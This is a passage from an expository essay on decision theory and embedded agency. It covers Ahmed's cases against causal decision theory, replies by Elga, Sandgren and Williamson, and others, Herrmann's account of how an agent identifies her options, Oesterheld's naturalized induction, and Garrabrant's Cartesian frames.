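Lewis also said which world should determine the score of an act that Emmy doesn't perform. Arif Ahmed explains his answer in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, which was published in 2014 under a different title. Suppose Richard Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. To find out what would have happened if he had, we consider worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before the press. Then, by a "small miracle", a neuron fires that did not fire in our world. Nixon presses the button, and events follow our laws from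 then on. An hour later his clothes are clean in those worlds, so pressing the button would have cleaned them.

This excludes worlds in which Emmy presses A because her brain was faulty all along, but it does so by exempting her from the laws for a moment. If our laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what she does, so a world with the same past and a different act must violate our laws somewhere. Lewis places this violation, or miracle, just before the act. The causal rule requires a value for every pair of an act and a dependency hypothesis, including pairs that could occur only through such a miracle.

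### Acts without causes

Causal graphs offer a different account of varying an act. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In the case of the parasite that makes people ill and fond of cats, one arrow runs from the parasite to petting the kitten and another from the parasite to illness. To evaluate petting, a theorist imagines an intervention, written do(pet). She deletes every arrow into the act, sets the act to "pet", and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

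On the earlier figures, the probability of the parasite is 0.8 given that she pets the kitten and 0.2 given that she refuses, while P(parasite | do(pet)) stays at the overall rate of 0.5. If petting is worth 1 and illness costs 10, the values are

Evidential: pet = 1 − 8 = −7, refuse = −2

Causal: pet = 1 − 5 = −4, refuse = −5

In the altered graph, nothing causes the agent to pet the kitten. Her act enters the model from outside, so this is the closest thing in standard decision theory to Demski and Garrabrant's "hole for the agent".

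Judea Pearl, who developed this method, remarks in *Causality* (2000) that if we include the whole universe in the model, interventions disappear, and causality disappears with them, because nothing is left outside to intervene. This did not worry him much, since a scientist normally studies one piece of the universe and treats the rest as background. It is more worrying for an agent who wants her model to include herself.

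*Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, already contained the ideas needed for a reply. An intervention can be an event inside the model. If we add a variable for whether the agent's choice is free of the parasite's influence, she can use ordinary conditional probability. She gets the causal answer if she conditions on both petting the kitten and her choice being free of that influence, and the evidential answer if she thinks the parasite is influencing her.

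She may also be unsure whether the parasite influences her choice. Let *r* be her credence that it does not, and suppose that people whose choice is free of its influence pet the kitten half the time. Her probability of having the parasite is then 0.8 − 0.3*r* given that she pets the kitten and 0.2 + 0.3*r* given that she refuses. Petting is better if *r* is greater than 5/6. On this account, the two sides can agree on the right formula and disagree instead about what influences her choice. Christopher Hitchcock took up the proposal in *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016) and extended it to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers.

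The reply answers much of Pearl's worry, because an intervention in this sense can have causes, as long as they are independent of the particular things she is uncertain about. If she tosses a coin to decide about the kitten, the toss has causes, but they have nothing to do with the parasite. The reply fails if she is uncertain about the causes of her choice themselves.

### Betting on the past

Ahmed built a case of just this kind. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She also believes that it makes sense to ask what she should do. A man called Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and she must choose between two bets on it:

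| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

P says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

She can't affect the past. If her credence in P is *p*, the causal rule gives

U(Bet 1) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

U(Bet 2) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is, so she takes it. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. She knows this beforehand, and a bookmaker could still win a dollar from her every time she played. An evidential agent uses the probability of P given each bet, so she values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and takes Bet 2.

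The case resembles Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is worse for the causal rule. Many people would take both boxes even with such a predictor, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. It would also be odd to believe in an infallible predictor, but plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

He also redescribes the bets. In every world that Lewis would use to evaluate them, Suzie can win $10 on Bet 1 only if a small miracle occurs. So Bet 1 wins her $10 if something breaks the laws and loses her $1 if nothing does, while Bet 2 loses her $10 in the first case and wins her $1 in the second. Suzie is certain that nothing will break the laws, but under the causal rule she should bet that something will.

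Sandgren and Williamson describe a case with only one bet. Simone is 99 percent confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. The bet's causal expected value is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or $9,899.90. But she is confident of winning only because she is confident that she won't bet, and if she does bet, she can only lose. As she comes to expect that she will bet, her credence in H falls, and at about 0.001 betting and not betting have equal expected value. A causal agent who deliberated like the man in Damascus would therefore end up indifferent between taking and declining a bet she is bound to lose.

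One could block these cases by denying that agents have choices if determinism is true. Ahmed answers that decision theory should apply to the choices people actually face, whatever physicists discover about them. He adds that chancy laws would cause the same trouble. Suppose Q is a claim about the distant past. One bet pays 3 if Q is true and −1 if not, and another pays 1 if Q is true and −3 if not. The first bet pays 2 more whether or not Q is true. But if the laws make Q 20 percent probable given the first bet and 80 percent probable given the second, the agent should expect to lose 0.2 on the first and gain 0.2 on the second.

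### How the bet is worded

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that Ahmed's case depends partly on its wording. P, the proposition that "the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2", seems to imply that she takes Bet 2. If so, she can make P false by taking Bet 1, and an agent who follows causal decision theory can take this into account and choose Bet 2. Such an agent can also choose Bet 2 if Billy settles the bet by watching which one she takes, because the payment then depends on her act and not on the past.

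Ahmed does give a more exact version, in which P concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Schwarz thinks this is still somewhat ambiguous, and that P should ideally list possible ancient states without mentioning what they cause. If we understand P that way, he finds the case much more like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state in the role of the prediction. He has no strong intuition about it but leans towards Bet 1.

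He is more troubled by another of Ahmed's cases, in which someone asks the agent whether a deterministic theory is true. She has strong evidence for the theory and cares only about speaking the truth. Let L say that the distant past, together with this theory, entails that she answers "no". If L is true and she answers "yes", the theory must be false, so her answer is false too. If L is false and she answers "no", the theory must again be false, so she has spoken the truth. In the other two cases, suppose that she is 95 percent confident of the theory. If a true answer is worth 1, her expected utilities are

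| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 0 | 0.95 |
| Answer "no" | 0.05 | 1 |

L is about the distant past, so she can't affect it, and answering "no" is better by 0.05 in each column. The causal rule therefore seems to require her to deny a theory she believes, even though all she wants is to tell the truth. This is hard to explain away as a trick of wording.

### Why the past and the laws cannot both stay fixed

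The short post *Decision-making under determinism* traces the trouble to the causal theorist's wish to hold both the past and the laws fixed, since an agent has no causal control over either. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what the agent does, which is supposed to be within her control.

Elga turns this into a proof in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021). Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 in a deterministic theory D, and will either raise her hand or not. Let H be the proposition that the world was in a state in 1900 that, under D, leads to her raising her hand.

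Suppose we hold her credence in D fixed at 0.9, whether or not she raises her hand. If she raises it, H is true in every world where D is true, so H must have a probability of at least 0.9. If she doesn't, H is false in every world where D is true, so H can have a probability of at most 0.1. But H is about 1900, and its probability was supposed to be the same in both cases. The same conflict arises whenever her credence in D is greater than one half.

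The proof doesn't depend on Lewis's miracles or on any other account of causation. Elga uses it to show that three commitments are inconsistent. The first is that someone who is confident of a deterministic theory and cares only about the truth should affirm that theory. The second is that she should take the dominant option in a version of Newcomb's problem where the good news concerns the world in 1900. The third is that the value of an option is an average of the values of the worlds in which she takes it, weighted by their probability on the supposition that she does. Evidential theorists readily reject the second. Elga, a causal theorist, finds all three attractive and is reluctant to give any of them up.

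### Denying that there is a decision

Joyce replied in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. As Sandgren and Williamson report, he holds that an agent whose states each entail a single act is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". On this view, she could not have done otherwise in any of the states, so she could not have done better. Most decisions still involve choice, because they can be described with coarser states. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, and neither settles whether she takes it. Suzie can't use coarser states, because her winnings depend on the fact that settles her choice.

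Savage's states already had to leave open which option the agent takes now, and Joyce in effect turns this restriction into a condition on what counts as a decision. This leaves Suzie without advice, even though she still has to do something and one of the bets loses money. Sandgren and Williamson also ask why it should matter what she wants. If she makes a choice when she picks up an umbrella in a deterministic world, it is odd that she stops making choices as soon as she cares about one of the causes of her choice.

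They give a case in which Joyce's condition doesn't help. An agent can press a red, green or blue button, and each possible state of the past rules out one of them:

| | Past rules out red | Past rules out green | Past rules out blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Blue | 10 | 10 | 0 |

She has a choice, because she can press either of two buttons in every column. If her credences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the causal formula gives red a value of 80 and each of the other buttons a value of 9, even though nobody who presses red ever gets the 100.

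### Leaving out impossible outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson propose leaving such outcomes out. Before calculating, the agent deletes every cell that she knows would involve violating the laws. For each act, she then redistributes her credence over the remaining columns. In symbols, P(K) becomes P(K | not D), where D is the proposition that one of the deleted hypotheses for that act is true. Red is now worth 0, while green and blue are worth 10 each. In Suzie's case, only one cell remains in each row, so Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1.

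A believer in determinism thinks that some outcomes would violate the laws of nature, but in ordinary decisions she usually doesn't know which, so she can't exclude any of them. She will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is merely reliable.

The numbers for Suzie are exactly the evidential ones, which raises the question of whether the theory is still causal. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she deletes cells because it is futile to try to break the laws, not because one act is better news than another. The distinction is coherent, but it has awkward consequences when she is slightly less than certain. If she is only 99 percent confident that winning $10 on Bet 1 would violate the laws, a strict version of the theory restores the cell and recommends Bet 1 again. A looser version, with a threshold at 99 percent, gives different advice at 98.99 percent than at 99.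 Sandgren and Williamson leave the choice between these versions open.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory still recommends taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem. Suppose, for example, that the predictor works out the agent's choice from the laws of nature and the state of her brain, and that she is certain he can't go wrong. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then violate the laws. If she deletes that outcome from her decision table, along with the one in which she takes a single empty box, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so she takes one box, as an evidential agent would.

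Boris Kment defends a related view in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*. He thinks an agent should evaluate each act assuming it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. If Suzie assumes that Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, she must assume that P is false, so she expects to lose $1. As with Sandgren and Williamson's proposal, she no longer holds her opinion about the past fixed while she varies the act.

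### Changing what she supposes

Other causal theorists keep every cell and change the account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Cian Dorr has argued that, if determinism is true, then had someone acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same and the distant past slightly different. On this view, P would have been true if Suzie had taken Bet 2, so she should take it. Schwarz objects that she would not have made the past different. If nothing good happens *because* she takes Bet 2, it is unclear why a causal theorist should count the better past in favor of taking it. One could reply that she does cause the difference, but Ahmed finds it incredible that every human action influences each of its own causes, back to 10 million BC.

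*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also by Williamson and Sandgren, attributes the problem to the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which the laws are "modally fragile", meaning that they would have been different if anyone had acted otherwise. One of its remedies is to let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are as they actually are but she does something else. This gives her what the causal rule requires but, as Elga points out, it abandons fairly basic assumptions about what a possibility is. A defender of this remedy also has to specify which contradictions hold in these worlds, because otherwise anything might follow from a choice she doesn't make.

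Dmitri Gallow makes a similar argument about prophecies. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, he considers an agent who hears from a reliable seer how her choice will turn out, and argues that some of the resulting puzzles are problems for theories of supposition, not for the causal rule. He may be right, but an agent can't use the rule to decide what to do without a theory of supposition.

The remaining option is for the agent to hold different things fixed in different decisions. When someone asks her about the laws, she holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, and when she is betting on the past, she does the reverse. Elga objects that nobody has said how the decision determines which to hold fixed, especially if it combines both kinds of bet. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* develops a causal theory of this kind. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*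 (2024) answers Elga by treating the laws as a kind of predictor and by using the fact that a causal agent's evaluations shift as she makes up her mind, as they did in Damascus. Fusco denies that a causal theorist must suppose acts from the same starting credences in both of Elga's problems.

### What philosophers had already found

Demski and Garrabrant complained that Emmy has an environment but no function from her acts to their results. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, made much the same complaint about the causal rule eight years before their survey first appeared. He argued that an agent in a deterministic world tries to estimate a value for each of two acts, and that one of these values is undefined. He concluded that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate. Howard Sobel had worried in 1988 that such an agent can't consistently think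 of both acts as open.

The undefined value corresponds to the entry missing from Emmy's description of her world, but she can get an undefined value without having a complete description. Several causal theories calculate the value of an act A from probabilities conditional on "A and K", where K is a state. If K settles that she won't do A, this conjunction has probability zero, and the calculation divides by zero. This can happen to a causal agent who has no idea what she will do, as long as each state she considers settles it, whereas it happens to an evidential agent only if she is certain what she will do.

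Lewis avoids the division by positing a miracle, but this conflicts with Herrmann's austerity requirement that a model include only what the agent thinks possible. Herrmann takes the requirement to rule out what he calls genuine counterfactuals, which depend on events of zero probability. Suzie is certain that she won't take Bet 1 while P is true, but Lewis's formula still gives that combination weight. So the causal rule can bring back the kind of impossible case that Jeffrey's framework removed.

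However, the philosophers' difficulty is narrower than the charge, because it arises only when an agent's payoffs depend on facts that settle her choice. For people, this happens only in contrived bets. The student can believe that her choice is fully determined and still work out that she should study, because nothing she wants depends on which ancient state of the world led her to study.

Emmy is less fortunate, because she may have copies. Suppose Emmy Models 1 and 2 play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. If Model 1 holds her credence about Model 2 fixed, defecting is better by 1 whatever Model 2 does. But if she is certain that they run the same program on the same inputs, and that the laws rule out any error, then they could choose differently only if the laws were violated. By Sandgren and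 Williamson's method, she deletes the two cells in which they choose differently, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. The shared program plays the same role here as the distant past in Suzie's bet, and Emmy may face such a choice every time she meets another machine of her own make.

The philosophers also take more as given. Lewis gives Suzie her dependency hypotheses, and the philosophers dispute how she should weigh them. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy could use a description of what happens, herself included, to form any opinion about what each of her acts would bring about. None of the replies to Ahmed answers that question, because each starts with a decision table that already lists the agent's acts.

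## How an agent identifies which events are her options

Suzie had two bets to choose between because whoever described her case specified them. The fourth of the five claims is that an agent's options are always specified this way, from outside the theory. This is true of both Savage's and Jeffrey's theories.

Savage's agent ranks every act in advance. She can use this ranking to choose from any set of options, but she can't work out from it which acts will be available to her.

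Jeffrey defines an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The student's algebra contains the propositions that she studies, that she passes, and that she passes without studying. On the earlier numbers, their utilities are 8, 9.25 and 10. Passing without studying has the highest utility in the algebra, but she can't simply choose it. She can choose to study, and nothing in Jeffrey's formula marks this difference. Someone has to specify separately that she is choosing between studying and not studying.

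Herrmann, who otherwise defends Jeffrey, considers this a gap, because richness requires the model to include all the agent's reasoning. Jeffrey himself wrote in 1977 that deliberating involves identifying your options as well as clarifying your preferences. Later writers have not filled the gap. When Ahmed states the evidential rule, for example, he begins by supposing that certain propositions describe the agent's options.

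Jeffrey takes the agent's credences as given too, and a defender could point out that nobody calls this a Cartesian boundary. But her credences are at least in the model, where we can check whether they are consistent. The model doesn't include her opinion about what she can do in any form that affects what she should do. We could add the proposition "I am able to study" to the algebra and give it a probability, but the formula for U would treat it like any other proposition.

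Herrmann sees the list of options as the last of several things that decision theorists used to take as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences but assumed probabilities. Savage derived the probabilities as well, but had the agent rank acts she thinks impossible. Jeffrey replaced those acts with propositions she can consider. Herrmann tries to derive the agent's options from the same credences and utilities.

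### Credences that follow desires

People deliberate about things they take to be under their control. If an agent controls whether something happens, learning that it would be good should make her more confident that it will happen. Herrmann calls this desirability tracking. Suppose the student hears about a picnic tomorrow. Dry weather is now more desirable, but she has no reason to think it more likely. If she hears instead that the exam counts double, studying is more desirable, and she should also be more confident that she will study.

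To state the condition, we need to distinguish a proposition E from the event L(E), that E is all the agent learns before she acts. E can be true without her learning it. A partition is strongly desirability tracking if, for every member A, there is some E she might learn such that

1. U(A | E) > U(B | E) for every other member B, and
2. P(A | L(E)) = 1.

Here U(A | E) is the utility of A and E together. Also, for any E she might learn, if the first part holds of a member, the second part must hold of it too. So each member could turn out to be the best, and if she learns that a member is the best, she is certain to make it true.

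In Herrmann's example, Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. He wants to fight unless Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. He can ask Phoebe, the titan of prophecy, whether Artemis will join. Phoebe never errs, but she may ignore the question. If he hears nothing, he will fight. Suppose his credence that Artemis will join is 0.4, and Phoebe has a 0.5 chance of answering whether or not Artemis will join. Suppose also that fighting is worth 10 against Apollo alone and −10 against both, and not fighting is worth 0.

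| | Credence | What Hyperion does | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis will join, and Phoebe says so | 0.2 | Doesn't fight | 0 |
| Artemis will join, and Phoebe is silent | 0.2 | Fights | −10 |
| Artemis will stay away, and Phoebe says so | 0.3 | Fights | 10 |
| Artemis will stay away, and Phoebe is silent | 0.3 | Fights | 10 |

For "Hyperion doesn't fight", let E be the event that Artemis will join. Given E, not fighting is worth 0 and fighting is worth −10, so the first part holds. If E is true, the probability that Hyperion doesn't fight is 0.5, because he may not learn E. If he does learn it, the probability is 1, so the second part holds too.

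For "Hyperion fights", the obvious choice of E is that Artemis will stay away. But he never declines to fight when she stays away, so the utility of not fighting in that case is 0/0. Herrmann therefore uses a proposition that is certain anyway, so that learning it is the same as learning nothing. Fighting is then worth

(−2 + 3 + 3) / 0.8 = 5

and not fighting is worth 0. When Phoebe is silent, he is certain to fight. Both members pass, so whether he fights is something he takes himself to control.

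Hyperion is uncertain whether he will fight only because he is uncertain what he will learn, and what he learns will settle his choice. An agent who expected to learn nothing relevant would already be certain of her choice, and on this account she would have no decision to make. The learning need not come from a prophet, since Herrmann also counts finishing a calculation in one's head as learning.

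In every world in Hyperion's algebra, he either fights or doesn't, and he has no further power to do otherwise in any of them. His control consists in how his credences are spread over the worlds. Herrmann compares this with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's treatment of chance. De Finetti proved that someone whose credences have a certain symmetry will behave as if she believed in objective chances and were unsure what they are, whether or not any such chances exist. Likewise, an agent can regard her act as up to her while holding that nature settles everything, so the account suits an embedded agent.

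One agent believed she would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. She thinks that an undamaged agent like her goes left whatever she learns, so nothing she could learn would both make going right the better act and make her certain to do it. By the strong condition, then, she doesn't take herself to control which way she goes. This identifies something odd about her beliefs, but it leaves her with no decision, when she could have had 10 by going right.

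The condition also excludes ties. Suppose the student likes studying at home and in the library equally, and nothing she could learn would change this. Her deliberation then makes no difference to which of the two she does. Herrmann would say that she controls whether she studies in one of the two places, but that the world determines which one.

### Trying and partial control

Agents often can't guarantee what they do. Jeffrey described trying as an act that changes the probabilities of some propositions without making any of them certain. For a proposition A and its negation, Herrmann's weak condition keeps the first part of the strong one and replaces the second with

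P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E)

A must be more probable given that the agent learns E than given only that E is true. This requirement separates the agent's response to learning E from the evidence E provides about the world. For example, if Artemis can force a fight, her arrival makes a fight more probable for reasons unrelated to Hyperion's deliberation.

Suppose that Hyperion carries out his decisions nine times in ten. If Artemis will join, the probability that Hyperion doesn't fight is 0.9 when he hears about it and 0.1 when he doesn't hear, or 0.5 overall. Hearing about it therefore raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that he fights is 0.74 before he knows whether Phoebe will answer, and it rises to 0.9 when she is silent. So there is evidence of the required kind for both members of the partition, fighting and not fighting.

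But Hyperion still fails the condition as Herrmann words it, because one clause requires that no other news break the pattern. If Phoebe says that Artemis will stay away, fighting is the better act, and Hyperion fights with probability 0.9. He would also have fought with probability 0.9 if Phoebe had been silent, so the news doesn't raise the probability. He plainly has partial control over whether he fights, so the clause is too strict. One could repair it by forbidding only news that makes an act best but *lowers* its probability.

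With three or more possibilities, expected utility can fall even when the best one becomes more probable. Suppose three possibilities are worth 10, 9 and −100, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The expected utility is −1.5. If the agent's efforts changed the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected utility would fall to −12.3. Herrmann therefore adds the condition that learning E must not raise the probability of any of the other possibilities.

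He also considers a stricter kind of trying, in which the value of A is the same whether E is merely true or she has learned it:

U(A | E) = U(A | L(E))

The agent then benefits from the news only by changing how probable A is. This fails if she can use the news again later. For example, Hyperion might learn that Artemis is coming and use the warning both to avoid the fight and to hide his horses. Herrmann doesn't think trying must always be of the strict kind. If the equation fails, we can infer that the agent isn't deliberating about this partition alone, or that learning E goes along with something else she cares about.

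The loosest condition doesn't involve a partition. It requires that, for anything the agent might learn, she expects to do better if she learns it than if it is merely true, so that U(L(E)) > U(E), though she may have no idea how. For the Hyperion who always carries out his decisions, Artemis's joining has utility −5, and learning that she will join has utility 0. But learning that she will stay away has utility 10, the same as her staying away, so this condition is also too strict.

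More events count as options under the weak conditions. The student may well expect that if she learned that a scholarship depended on passing, she would work harder and be more likely to pass. If she could also learn something that made failing better, she might have partial control over passing under the weak condition, as well as control over studying. Herrmann's account lets us find both partitions in her credences, but we still have to say which one she should use when she compares her options.

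### Whether tracking is enough for control

Herrmann leaves open whether an agent who satisfies one of these conditions must take herself to have control. The loosest condition isn't sufficient, because she might enjoy knowing the truth, and so prefer worlds in which she learns E to worlds in which E is true but she doesn't learn it. In the rest of his dissertation, he treats desirability tracking as if it were sufficient, to see how much it can explain.

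The strong condition also seems to count some events as an agent's options when they are not. Suppose a patient's surgeon wants whatever is best for her and reads every scan when she does. If a scan shows that an operation would help her, she is certain the surgeon will operate, and if it shows that an operation would harm her, she is certain the surgeon won't. Her credences about the operation follow her desires perfectly, even though the surgeon makes the decision.

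Herrmann discusses two additions that might help. One is based on Ramsey's remark that an agent's present choice is irrelevant, from her own point of view, to anything in the past. It would require her credences about her options to be independent of past events. Herrmann finds this far too restrictive and cites Ahmed's arguments against it. The requirement also doesn't exclude the surgeon unless something in the past bears on whether she will operate.

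The other addition replaces the conditional probability of A given L(E) with the probability that learning E would *cause* A. This deals with the surgeon, who reads the scan herself and would operate even if the patient never saw it. But it brings causation back into a framework that Jeffrey valued for avoiding it. The agent would need opinions about what her learning causes before she could identify her options, and we would have to settle what she holds fixed when she forms those opinions.

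Control may not require tracking. Herrmann assumes throughout that the agent expects to respond rationally to what she learns. But a smoker may be sure that she will have a cigarette tonight whatever she reads about lung disease. She fails every version of the test for a partition, even though smoking tonight seems to be up to her. The test can't distinguish an act beyond her control from one she controls but expects to choose irrationally.

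So the account answers part of the fourth claim. A theorist no longer has to supply the list of options if the agent's credences about her own future conduct have the right pattern. But the account assumes that pattern, and we still need to know how an agent who starts with a description of the physical world could come to have it.

### Finding oneself in a physical world

Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory*, argues that both rules have trouble at this earlier stage. The problem he raises is wider than identifying options, because an agent with a purely physical model of the world must work out which parts of it are her before she can work out which events are her acts.

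He starts with an easy case. An agent considers five possible worlds equally probable, each of which may be a cellular automaton, the kind of grid that Orseau and Ring used, and then she makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains no agent who makes that observation. The other two each contain exactly one agent who does, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. In this case, the agent in one world presses a button and the agent in the other doesn't. Conditional on pressing it, she is therefore certain she is in the first world. An evidential agent can now compare the two worlds and choose.

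All of this depends on finding agents, observations and acts in a description that mentions only cells. Observations are, for example, numbers or strings of text, while the model contains only physical things. Bensinger calls the task of connecting the two "building phenomenological bridges". A world of rocks obviously contains no agents, but Oesterheld doesn't know of a general way to decide harder cases.

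He gives two examples in which the bridge affects the choice. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents who want the same things are in separate rooms, each with a button. If the first agent presses her button, she creates 1 unit of utility, and if the second presses hers, she creates −50. You know that you are the first agent, and you must decide whether to press.

Suppose the second agent is similar enough that you might be her as well. If you think you are equally likely to be either, pressing has a causal expected utility of

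0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5

and you shouldn't press. If the second agent doesn't count as you, the causal value of pressing is 1 better than the value of not pressing, so you should press. The evidential rule is less sensitive here. If you are certain that the two of you choose alike, pressing is worth 1 − 50, or −49, whether or not the second agent is you.

In One Button Per World, the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. The button creates 1 unit in the first world and −50 in the second. If the agent in the second world counts as you, you can't tell from your observations which world is real. With equal credences, pressing is again worth −24.5 under either rule. If she doesn't count as you, you can rule out her world because you exist and are looking at a button, so pressing is worth 1. Applying either rule therefore requires knowing whether she counts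 as you, which neither rule determines.

Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective answer. He suspects that claims that a physical process runs a given program are neither true nor false, because there seems to be no way to test them. Judging such claims by how closely the process's results match the program's could miss relevant differences. Two methods of sorting a list, for example, always give the same result but can work quite differently inside, and he thinks such a difference could matter to which process is you. A commenter on the post objected that if there is no fact about where agents are, there is no objectively correct decision theory either. Oesterheld accepted that his view leads to some relativism about decision theory, and suggested that decision theories may resemble goals and starting probabilities, which also have no further justification.

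An evidential agent can avoid the problem by pretending to be an extra, non-physical entity that exists in every possible world and affects none of them. She then asks how the physical events in each world correlate with this entity's choice. In One Button Per Agent, she doesn't have to decide whether either of the two physical agents is her. She doesn't press, because both would do the same as she does.

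A causal agent can't use this method unless we redefine causation to let the imaginary entity's choice "logically" cause what the physical agents do. The entity has no physical influence, so under the usual definition every act would have the same value. An evidential agent can use the method, but in One Button Per World she refuses to press even if the second world very obviously contains nothing like her, because she no longer treats her own existence as evidence. Oesterheld is unsure what to make of the proposal. It is also an odd remedy for a Cartesian boundary, because it locates the agent in the physical world by imagining her outside it, though he stresses that this is a useful fiction and not a claim about what the agent is.

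Herrmann's condition isn't enough for an agent to identify her acts. It picks out physical events whose probabilities follow her desires, and if both agents in One Button Per Agent learn the same things, the movements of both hands will follow her desires equally well. The causal version of the condition might select one hand. More basically, though, every version refers to L(E), the event that *she* learns E. In a purely physical model this is an event in a particular brain or circuit, and she needs to know which one is hers before she can apply the condition.

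### Cartesian frames

In the theory of Cartesian frames, Garrabrant and colleagues study what follows from each way of dividing the same possible worlds between an agent and an environment, rather than asking where the agent is. A frame over a set of worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's choices, E is the set of the environment's choices, and · is the function that returns a world in W for each pair of choices.

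Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) has a simple example with four worlds:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

A set of worlds S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside it:

S is ensurable if there is an *a* in A such that *a* · *e* is in S for every *e* in E

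The agent can ensure that she has an umbrella or ensure that she doesn't. She can also ensure anything that follows from one of these, such as that she has an umbrella or it rains. This gives seven sets of worlds she can ensure: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and the set of all four. She controls a set if she can both ensure and prevent it. She therefore controls the set of worlds where she has an umbrella, but not the set where she has an umbrella or it rains, because she can't prevent the second.

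A frame changes what it means to have options. A theorist usually has to decide whether a speaker's act is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. In a frame, both are facts about the world that she can make true or false, so the theorist doesn't have to pick one as her output. Once we have a frame, Soares's question about what an agent could have done has a definite answer.

Now swap the rows and columns:

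| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the rain |
| Sun | Umbrella in the sun | No umbrella in the sun |

The worlds are the same, but in this frame the weather is the agent. The weather controls whether it rains, and the person with the umbrella is part of its environment. In a third frame over these worlds, the agent controls everything, so the frame has four rows, one for each world, and a single column. Nothing in the mathematics makes any of these frames the right one.

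We can also let the person see the weather before she chooses. She then has two more rows, taking the umbrella exactly when it rains and taking it exactly when it is sunny, so she controls whether her umbrella matches the weather. We might regard "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as her basic options and the new rows as policies built from them. But we could equally regard matching and not matching as basic, and build "umbrella" and "no umbrella" from those. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately favors neither description.

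In this theory, an agent observes whether S is true if she can make her choice depend on it. More exactly, for any two of her rows, there must be a row that gives the same worlds as the first when the result is in S and the same worlds as the second when it isn't. Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one choice, an agent can't observe anything she controls. For example, if she controlled whether she has an umbrella and could also observe it, she could adopt the policy of having one exactly when she doesn't, and no world fits that policy.

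This claim is related to Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, but it is more precise and much weaker. The theorem implies only that she can't use the fact of whether she will take her umbrella as an input to her choice. It doesn't rule out her having a credence of 0.8 that she will take it, because the theory as Garrabrant and colleagues present it contains no probabilities.

Frames can also represent an agent who might never have existed. We can take the frame in which she sees the weather and add a third column for a meteor that strikes before her birth, with every row in that column leading to the same world. She now controls nothing, because the meteor may already have struck, so she can't ensure that she has an umbrella. But she can ensure that she has an umbrella *if there is no meteor*, and if we delete the column, she controls the same things as before. It isn't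 obvious how to express this with Soares and Hutter's fixed channels.

### A choice of description that matters

In one respect, frames do remove the fixed boundary between agent and environment, because Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that move it. Externalizing a choice transfers it from the agent to the environment. For example, we might stop treating a two-person team as the agent and instead treat one player as the agent and her teammate as part of her environment. Internalizing a choice transfers it from the environment to the agent.

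But each frame still contains a boundary, and its agent can choose freely among her rows. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes this free choice as its most basic assumption. The theory describes what a person or the weather could do if we treated either as an agent. But because it assumes free choice, it can't explain why a person has options and the weather doesn't.

The choice of frame would be harmless if every frame led to the same decision. One Button Per Agent shows that it doesn't. If only the first agent is the chooser, we get this frame, with utilities in place of worlds:

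| | Second agent presses | Second agent doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| First agent presses | −49 | 1 |
| First agent doesn't press | −50 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in each column. If we treat the two agents as a single chooser who always does the same thing in both rooms, there are only two rows and one column:

| | Utility |
|---|---|
| Both press | −49 |
| Neither presses | 0 |

Not pressing is now better. The two frames correspond to the two ways of thinking that Garrabrant described in his exchange with Carlsmith and Beckstead, "I am a physical object" and "I am an algorithm".

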